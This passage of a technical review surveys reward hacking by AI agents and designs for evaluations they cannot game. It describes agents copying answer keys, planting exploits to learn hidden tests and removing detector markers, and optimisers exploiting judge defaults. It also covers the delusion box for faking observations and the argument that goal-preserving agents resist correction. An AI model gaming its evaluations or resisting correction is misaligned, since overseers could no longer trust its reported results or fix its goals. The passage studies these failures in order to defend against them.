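Prompt optimisers can go wrong in similar ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In one system, a language model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ones.

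One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder of a few words in square brackets. The judge then wrote prose without the rating fields the harness expected, and the harness silently recorded a 3 whenever it couldn't read a rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best one.

A program that gives every codebase the same rating can have a lower average error than a judge that reads the code. Suppose reviewers rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33. A program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.67.

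The optimiser could benefit from the default rating without having any information about it. The harness treated missing evidence as an acceptable result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector did when an agent removed the detector's markers. Counting unreadable output as a failed rating would have prevented this particular mistake.

A different failure came from wrong labels. A program that prepared the test cases marked a contract clause as acceptable when a piece of text was missing from the record, even if a human reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. When an agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the evaluation marked this as an error, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Hidden test cases would not have revealed the damage if the same program had mislabelled them too.

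### Checks that a model judge cannot overrule

Wahi responded with a system called PROCTOR, in which one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the "Teacher", judges the draft. None of these models can read files or apply changes. A separate agent, the orchestrator, runs the tests and applies approved changes.

If S is the current prompt and p is a proposed change, the orchestrator applies p only when

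M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

where M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and T is 1 if the Teacher approves. It then runs the training cases again and keeps the change only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the pass rate. The Teacher can reject a change that passes the mechanical checks, but it cannot save one that fails them.

| Mechanical check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Example cap | More than one new example |
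| Edit cap | More than two edits to the instructions, or five for an approved restructuring |
| Tool leak | New text that tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services |
| Parse and contract | A prompt that the program can no longer read, or one with a different declared output format |

The last check would probably have stopped the placeholder prompt if the change had removed the required output format. The limits on edits and examples make it harder for the optimiser to copy training cases into the prompt a few at a time.

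Wahi lists 13 rejections or reversals in roughly 50 rounds. In six of them, the change passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, but the pass rate then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is a good argument for rerunning the tests instead of relying on a model's opinion of an edit.

The list slightly overstates how well the automatic checks worked. It includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere was caught only by a human audit. It also includes two changes that had too many examples because the optimiser's instructions allowed three while the check allowed one.

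The rule also has a gap in the contract suites with free-form answers, where a language model decides whether each answer passes, so R also depends partly on that model's judgement. In another case, an optimiser found that a judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain keywords, and added a preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems. A short edit like that could pass the mechanical checks and raise R. It would probably also raise the score on hidden cases if the same judge marked them.

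PROCTOR keeps some cases hidden when a suite is large enough. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only suite where the evidence supports claiming that the gains carried over. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is two more passes, and repeating a run with no changes could shift the result by one case.

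A judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since people rated the 15 directories and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest.

### A test case that no honest agent can pass

In another of Wahi's loops, an agent passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite by copying the expected answers from the results of earlier evaluations, which were still in its workspace. Without file tools or those old results, it passed 68.1% of the cases.

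On six suites, every run with access to the old results scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean figures may slightly understate what the agents could do, because removing the tools sometimes caused other problems. In one set of runs, four cases timed out after the agent received a prompt to read a file it could not open.

An error in the 47-case suite exposed the copying. One case wrongly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, but the agents with access to the files gave it.

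Wahi now adds cases like this on purpose and calls them canaries. With one canary in a suite of 47, an honest agent should score at most 46, or 97.9%. A perfect score triggers an audit before the system accepts any result. This check works without knowing how the agent got the answers, so it can catch leaks nobody anticipated.

A canary would not catch the keyword preamble, because that trick doesn't require the answer key. An agent could also recognise the canary and fail it deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this. A lenient model judge marking the canary might pass a wrong answer and cause a false alarm.

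Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that ImpossibleBench also uses tests that no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench uses them to measure how readily models cheat, whereas Wahi hides them among ordinary cases to detect cheating.

The failures Wahi reports are believable and their causes are easy to follow, but the numbers come from one author's account of private systems. Most of the ten suites have fewer than 20 cases, all the models belong to one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The evidence shows these failures can happen in working systems, but not how common they are or how well PROCTOR would work elsewhere.

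### Selecting agents on the hidden score

In SpecBench and the kernel study, the search could choose a bad program because it used only the visible score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system that selects by the hidden score. An inner agent improves code using a visible score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's program, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the resulting agent does better on hidden data.

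The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score. A system that selected on that score might have accepted them.

The researchers used GPU kernels to measure how much hacking fell along this lineage. They put each kernel into one or more of three kinds of model, giving 38 kernel-model pairs. A pair counted as hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast by itself but, in training, either kept less than half of that speedup or crashed.

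| Agent | Hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 55% | 21 |
| Agent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The drop from the first agent to the final one is only nine pairs. If the pairs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 45 points, and one more hack by the final agent would have made the interval include zero. The final agent and the human-designed one differ by only three pairs, which could easily be chance.

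The pairs aren't fully independent either, since one kernel can appear in several models. But all four agents worked on the same pairs, so comparing the agents pair by pair might give a clearer answer than comparing their totals. More pairs would make the estimate for these agents more precise, but we would need more lineages to learn whether hacking usually falls.

An agent can also get a low hacking rate by failing to make kernels faster, because a kernel with no isolated speedup cannot count as a hack. I would want to see each agent's average speedup next to its hacking rate before concluding that the later agents were more honest.

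One plausible reason for an improvement is that the final agent's code-writing prompts included a reminder that a private test would score the result and that general solutions were better. The agent also had a rule against choosing lucky high scores, but replaying its runs showed that this rule had never changed a choice.

The agent also added a patch to stop one task's scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The patch seems to have been a genuine repair, but it means that code written by the system being scored could affect how the hidden tests ran. A less helpful patch might have done so too, so it is unclear how well the hidden evaluation was protected.

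Weco AI produced AIDE², SpecBench and the kernel study, with many of the same authors. The three results are consistent with each other if the choice of selection score matters a great deal, but nobody has yet tested this by running the same agents on the same tasks and changing only the score.

### When reading the code works better

Hidden tests are not always the best way to find cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made it easy to hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The researchers used hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files to detect cheating, and compared the results with human review.

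The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests barely improved detection. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly.

This conflicts with SpecBench less than it may seem to. EvilGenie uses short programming problems, where a list of copied answers is easy to see. A program with an honest mistake can fail the same hidden tests as one that cheats, so the tests alone can't distinguish them. In SpecBench, many programs contained no cheating, and their faults appeared only when features had to work together. A judge would have had to notice those faults in thousands of lines of code.

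Model judges also miss many hacks in harder cases. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark with 517 records of agents at work, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that an outside evaluation of it was almost unusable. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

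METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

The estimated time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
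|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, cheats on six, honestly solves two and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the six tasks are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the way cheating is scored can change it a lot.

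METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a score that others might try to raise, because cheating then earns no credit. The score may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or overestimate it if METR missed some of the cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts instead removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

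METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

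## Agents that judge a change by their present goals

An edit that writes 1.0 into a program's accuracy field gets a top score if the edited code does the scoring, but shows no improvement if the original code does. Several researchers have therefore looked for designs in which a system judges each change by the standard it had before the change. Most of this work is theoretical, and much of it predates language models that can rewrite programs.

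### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that keeps a change only while reward comes in faster after it than before. The learner's clock never resets, and time spent on learning counts like any other time. Before the learner changes its policy (the probabilities that determine its actions), it saves the old values on a stack.

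At certain checkpoints, the algorithm tests the latest surviving change. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, t′ the time of that change, and t″ the time of the surviving change before it, or 0 if there was none. The change stays only if

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

Otherwise the algorithm restores the old policy and tests the next change down the stack.

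Suppose a learner collects 100 reward in its first 1,000 steps and then changes its policy. If it collects 60 in the next 400 steps, its reward rate is 0.15 since the change and 160/1,400, or 0.114, since the start. The algorithm keeps the change because the rate since the change is higher. Comparing 0.15 with the old rate of 0.10 would give the same result, because the overall rate always lies between the rates before and after the change. If the learner collects only 40, the rates since the change and since the start are both 0.10, and the algorithm undoes the change because it requires the rate since the change to be strictly higher.

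A change that passes one test can fail a later one. Suppose the learner keeps the first change, makes a second at step 1,400, and then collects only 30 reward in 600 steps. The second change fails because the reward rate since step 1,400 is 0.05 per step, below the 0.09 since the first change. The first change now fails too, because 0.09 is below the 0.095 since the start. The algorithm undoes both, even if the second change caused the whole drop. Because the test counts all later reward, an early change can pass by making later learning easier, but it can also fail because of later mistakes.

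The test doesn't check how reward was obtained, so a change that brings in reward without doing the task passes as easily as one that does the task. In one version, the policy could also influence when the next test took place, and so delay its own evaluation. Schmidhuber and colleagues allowed this because nobody knows in advance how long a change needs before its benefits appear.

The test also has no control group. Suppose a change makes the learner 50% better, but all rewards halve at the same moment. Its reward rate falls from 0.10 to 0.075, and the algorithm undoes a good change. If the tasks get easier instead, the algorithm keeps a useless change. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

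The algorithm helped in maze experiments where a learner had to find growing sets of goals. When the learner carried its knowledge from one set to the next, adding the algorithm cut the search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million, with the best settings for each version. Only 63 policy changes remained at the end, compared with 996 without the algorithm. Some of the changes it removed had been real successes. After finding the fifth goal, the learner favored that goal's solution too strongly, and undoing part of that bias made the sixth goal easier to find.

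### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm has to run a bad change before it can detect the harm. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a machine that would make a change only after proving that it helps.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the possible responses of the environment, what counts as reward, and a utility function u, which typically gives the expected total of future reward. The search looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

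u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Once it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side takes into account every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber calls these changes globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent and u is the right measure.

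The machine may even rewrite its utility function u, but only if it can prove that the change is better as judged by the old u. Suppose a rewrite would make u return its maximum value whatever happened. The changed machine would have no reason to keep earning the old reward, so the rewrite would normally be a loss under the old u, and the machine could not use sound axioms to prove it better.

Useful proofs are hard to find. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about arithmetic have no proof in any given consistent system of axioms, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. The practical obstacles are probably worse. A proof has to cover how new code affects all future reward, including through later rewrites, in an environment about which the machine has only partial information. Passing 200 coding tasks is evidence that a rewrite helps, but proving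 that it raises expected reward requires axioms that connect those tasks to future ones.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either exactly. This is easier for some changes, and Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling a subroutine's speed with negligible overhead. Even then, the machine has to find the proof. His initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their probability, which falls steeply with length. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps per second, the searcher could need over 60,000 years to give that program 20 steps.

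A proof also preserves any mistake in the stated goal. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are both 1. Suppose the designer meant those bits to report a finished task, but a loose wire can also set them. A rewrite that makes the machine shake the wire would then count as an improvement under the axioms, and one that corrects the axiom as a loss.

A false axiom about the environment can also make the machine's system inconsistent. This happens if the machine observes something that the axiom rules out and records the observation as a theorem. In standard logic, every statement can be proved in an inconsistent system, including the statement that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that axioms stated in probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, since an unlikely observation doesn't contradict a claim about what is likely.

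### The delusion box

A system can also raise its score without changing its code or its goal, by changing what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on the environment's response and passes the result to the agent, so the agent can leave the response unchanged or replace it with anything else.

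Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that know, or can learn, that the box exists:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as its observations report it | Yes, to write those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
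| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it can earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box earns at least p on average. Honest work earns at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could get full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

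p > 1 / (2 − r)

This threshold is 56% if honest work earns 0.2, and 91% if it earns 0.9. The agent may well switch sooner, because the calculation favors honest work. Once it is sure of the box, it has an action that always earns full reward, as in Africa and Ting's lemma.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence. Each step of delay halves the value it places on a goal, so a shortcut is attractive even if it probably won't work. If faking success took three observations and achieving it took ten actions, the agent would try the box whenever the probability of it working was above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

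The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it would learn little about the world from its own program. Ring and Orseau make this argument about a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The result is little help to someone who wants a theorem prover or a cleaning robot, because an agent that seeks only information has no particular interest in theorems or clean floors.

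Requiring proof wouldn't solve the problem either. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine could still use the box. If u counts observed reward, the machine might prove that faking its observations raises u, and it could fake them without changing u.

They then let the environment read and alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code could change only into a program that always received zero reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to preserve its code, because the box guaranteed full reward for as long as the code stayed intact.

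Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its raw observations. Such a cleaning robot could predict that putting a picture of a clean room in front of its camera would leave the room dirty. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a poor one would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That seems right for gross errors, but a model can be good enough for everyday work and still be wrong about which observations the agent has tampered with.

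### When an agent would leave its own goal alone

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats choosing a new goal separately from faking observations. In its model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by submitting a certain command instead of a move. Suppose it expects to win six of its next ten games if it keeps its goal. It would have no reason to play well with the new goal, and would win only one.

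| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future game by the utility function it will have then. It prefers the replacement because its later self will count every game as a success. The ignorant agent scores future games by its present utility function but assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so it is indifferent between the two choices and may replace its goal by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how its changed self will play, so it rejects the replacement.

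Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. An optimal agent would not pick a successor that would act worse in a situation that could arise, because that choice would have a lower value by the original function than keeping its present policy. It could still make harmless changes, such as replacing part of its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

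Self-improving programs can resemble the two agents that fail. A program that edits its evaluator, then uses the edited version to decide whether to keep the edit, is close to the hedonistic agent. A program that tidies its logging code without predicting how this will affect a detector that reads the log is closer to the ignorant agent.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know which actions will modify it and what those actions will lead to, and it must choose optimally. Its utility functions and its beliefs about the environment must not depend on the modifications themselves. Only the agent can change its goal in this model, so the theorem doesn't cover changes made by someone else. It also covers only situations that can arise from the agent's chosen actions, so a later policy could be bad in situations the agent never expects to reach. A language-model agent that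 edits a large codebase may not know which of its edits will affect its later behavior.

The theorem also does not rule out the delusion box. The chess agent has no reason to replace its utility function, but it may have a reason to hack the chess program to report wins, because its utility function depends on those reports and faking them leaves the function unchanged.

Resistance to changing the goal is also a drawback if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent judges a correction by the utility function that its designers want to correct, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. An agent meant to learn its goals from people could prefer to stop learning and keep its current goals. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might remove the code that makes it explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

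### Forecasting what a new experience would teach

Judging the future by present goals is called current-utility optimisation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical version called MCVL. It works with value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring and improves those estimates from stored experiences. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

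MCVL treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent:

1. It compares the observed reward with the prediction of a learned reward model. If they are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies in a model of the environment and scores their behavior with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
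4. It stores the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the task.

The score of a run of n steps is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ

where r̂ is the predicted reward at each step, Q̂ₙ is the estimated value of what comes afterwards, and γ is the discount factor.

In a small grid world called Box Moving, for example, the agent should push a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, but an agent that keeps returning to it also pushes the box down. When the agent first reaches that cell, its current reward model does not predict the extra 5. The copy trained on this experience learns to seek the cell, but the current reward model counts the downward pushes as losses. The copy therefore scores worse, and MCVL discards the experience.

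Training the copies for long enough is essential. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single training step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behavior changed only after its value estimates had begun to rate the hack higher, and by then the scorer rated it higher too. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward did not work well either, because some surprises were legitimate and useful.

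### Results in seven environments

The tests used four grid worlds and three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

| Environment | Intended task | How the agent can hack the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | Keep returning to a cell that pays 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross it when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
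| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a small region for 15 steps to earn 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front end low to trigger a faulty sensor |

Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. Over ten runs per environment, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an "Oracle" learner trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error.

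It is less clear how much of this came from the forecasts. In another test, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions, without checking any experiences. This simpler method matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments. So in many cases, preventing the reward model from learning about the hack was enough.

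The forecasts made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor. Without them, nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst Oracle run. The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was uneven because MCVL's forecasts used a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. MCVL needed this to avoid the hack, since the agent's deluded observations did not show the true state of the world.

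Opryshko and colleagues also examined the approach in *Correlated Proxies*, which penalises a policy for straying too far from a known safe one. They calculated whether any penalty strength would rank the Oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, none did in any of the ten runs, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the legitimate improvement.

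### What the agent must know before it starts

MCVL needs some initial data without hacking, because its first reward model has to learn what ordinary success looks like. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in safe versions without the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they were unlikely to trigger the false rewards. In Box Moving, MCVL hacked as much as the ordinary learner without initial training, but 300 training steps in the safe version prevented hacking in every run.

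Building a safe version requires already knowing about the loophole. Random data avoids this requirement only when the hack is hard to find by accident. Early on, an agent that writes its own code may come across a way to pass a weak test.

The protection can also weaken when the real environment looks different from the initial one. In Absent Supervisor, MCVL caught hacks less consistently when the number of supervisors was increased from one to ten, although the change was purely visual. The reward model had not seen so many supervisors, and its predictions became much less accurate.

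Opryshko and colleagues guarantee that if each estimated return is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. In the grid worlds, the discount factor γ was typically 0.95 and the forecasts ran for 30 steps. With these settings, a reward model that was wrong by up to 0.1 per step could put the estimated return off by 1.57, even with perfect value estimates. MCVL might therefore accept an experience that lowered the true return by 3.1, when the highest possible return was 20.

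The real loss should usually be smaller, because the same frozen model scores both copies and many of its errors cancel. But the guarantee applies to one experience at a time and doesn't limit the total harm from accepting many. The reward model also keeps learning from the experiences MCVL accepts, so the standard for judging the next one can slowly change.

With the checks, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Most of the tests ran the forecasts with the environment's true dynamics, which an agent in the real world would not have. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned simulation only in Box Moving, where it worked just as well.

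MCVL can't correct a false standard that the reward model has already learned. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model had learned from the initial data that boosts were valuable, it would give a high score to a copy of the agent that circled to collect them, and MCVL would accept the experience that taught the copy to circle.

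## What makes an evaluation external, and what it costs

An outside test of whether the boat finished the race would have exposed the mistake that MCVL could not correct. An evaluation is external if the system cannot change its criteria, data or records. People usually also want the system to be unable to see or learn the test cases, and the criterion to depend on what happens in the world.

### Three conditions that can come apart

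A language-model judge that runs on a locked server and uses a published rubric is protected from editing, but it may have no other protection. Over many attempts, an agent can learn which outputs the judge scores highly, then get high scores for work that fails in use.

Hiding the scoring code is also a weak safeguard on its own. Node 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't see the code that scored it, but could still remove the markers the code relied on.

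Suppose a company scores a maintenance program by how many hours its servers are down. Downtime is a real outcome, but if the program writes the outage log, it can omit entries, and if it can identify which servers are scored, it can neglect the others.

Lenat's protected layer and PROCTOR's mechanical checks guard against forbidden edits, but neither safeguard by itself connects the score to an outcome.

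Even a test that meets all three conditions is a proxy. Suppose outside auditors measure how long hospital patients wait, using a secret random sample and records that the scheduling program can't alter. The program can still cut waiting times by shortening each patient's appointment with the doctor.

### What repeated testing does to a hidden test set

A system can still learn about hidden test cases, because every score it receives contains a little information about them. How much this damages the evaluation depends on how the system uses the scores.

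Take k candidate programs, all fixed before testing, and n independent test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured pass rate is within

t = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, which gives these margins:

| Candidates fixed in advance | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |
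| 1,000,000 | 20.9 points | 6.6 points |

The margin for 1,000 candidates accounts for the selection effect because it holds for whichever candidate scores highest. Adding candidates widens the margin fairly slowly because k, the number of candidates, appears inside a logarithm.

A search that reacts to its scores can inflate them much more. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions and a program doesn't know any of the answers. It submits 1,000 random answer sheets and receives a score for each. The best sheet would score about 61%. The program then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote among all the sheets.

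After the reversals, the average sheet answers about 53% of the test questions correctly. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined sheet gets about 96% of the 200 questions right. It would get 50% of new questions right.

The 46-point error is consistent with the 16-point margin because the program built its last sheet from the earlier scores. Each of the 1,000 sheets could have gone into the vote as it was or reversed, so there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. To cover all of them, the inequality would need a margin too wide to be useful. A self-modifying program can do something similar, though less efficiently, by keeping and combining edits that happened to raise its score.

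Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 to limit this damage. A gatekeeper program compares each result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden result with noise added and counts the query against a limited budget. The method can answer very many queries, as long as few of them reveal a large difference.

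The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published the same year, is a simpler method for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With five-point steps starting from 50%, the 1,000 random sheets would usually change the reported score only once or twice, so the program would have almost nothing to guide its vote.

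The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, and the method hides real improvements smaller than a step. Suppose each of an agent's edits adds two points, which is less than a step. A system that keeps only edits with a visible gain will discard them all. A larger test set allows smaller steps, but someone has to write the cases and pay to run them. Neither method helps if the criterion is wrong, since fresh cases would contain the same mistake.

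### ANCHOR's outside supervisor

In some designs, an outside evaluator advises the system while it learns. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to AZR and R-Zero, two systems that train language models on tasks they invent. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a program checks the answer. The reward from that check helps update both the proposer and the solver.

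ANCHOR does not change this reward. A separate language model reads the tasks, the solver's reasoning and output, and statistics on the results. It comments on errors and risks without supplying correct answers, and the harness merges its comments into the agents' prompts for later rounds.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the trained models would resist misleading memories, using a benchmark from Shao and colleagues' work on agents that misevolve. They also trained versions with a fixed prompt based on ANCHOR's instructions, to separate the effect of live feedback from the effect of the instructions.

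| Model | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |

These rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests 41 test cases. If so, ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt by 12 cases on R-Zero-8B, which is hard to dismiss as luck, but by only one on AZR-Coder-14B, which could easily be chance. There were also small losses compared with self-training alone, of 1.8 points in R-Zero-4B's average mathematics score and 0.9 points in R-Zero-8B's coding score.

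The agents can't rewrite the supervisor, but they learn from its feedback what it objects to. The feedback is meant to teach them this, but it would make the supervisor a poor final judge. Shi and colleagues used separate benchmarks for their safety results, which avoids this problem. They found that feedback on the results of running code, the part most closely tied to an outcome, helped most.

### What anchors an evaluator that changes

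ANCHOR's supervisor stayed the same throughout training, so the agents could eventually outgrow it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, first published in June 2026 and later revised, describes a search that improves evaluators and agents together.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the agents, while the search develops challengers to that evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of labelled examples. For paper reviewers, the labels are real accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on those examples.

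The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's success rate. After S successes and F failures, the estimate is a low percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. At the 5th percentile, nine successes in ten tries give about 0.64, while 80 in 100 give about 0.73. The longer record gets the higher estimate despite its lower average, so a short lucky streak is less likely to decide the comparison.

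When an evaluator is replaced, the system erases every score that depended on it. Otherwise, agents could keep an advantage they had gained by meeting the old evaluator's criteria. In a control run without erasure, the agents' ranking barely changed after a replacement.

The anchor consists of the fixed labels and the scoring and orchestration code, which the agents can't edit. The agent that proposes edits can request results only on training examples, and the search selects evaluators using separate validation examples. Because the search reuses these validation examples, evaluators could still adapt to them. The final results come from held-out tests.

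On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the evolved coder passed 82.1% of these final tests, while a coder produced by a search with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0%. These percentages could come from a test set of as few as 28 tasks, in which case the evolved coder passed two more tasks than the other.

The results for paper writing are harder to interpret because the paper-writing system has no labels of its own. At about the same search cost, four model reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. A longer search raised the new system's average to 40.5%, but one reviewer accepted 5% of those papers and another accepted 86%. No human reviewers read them, so it is unclear which model was more accurate.

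The search also rewarded reviewers for rejecting generated papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and machine-written papers at similar rates, which would be fair if the two groups were equally good. We can't tell from the labels whether they were, because the labels cover other papers. Labels used as an anchor become less informative as the agents' work becomes less like the labelled examples.

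### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

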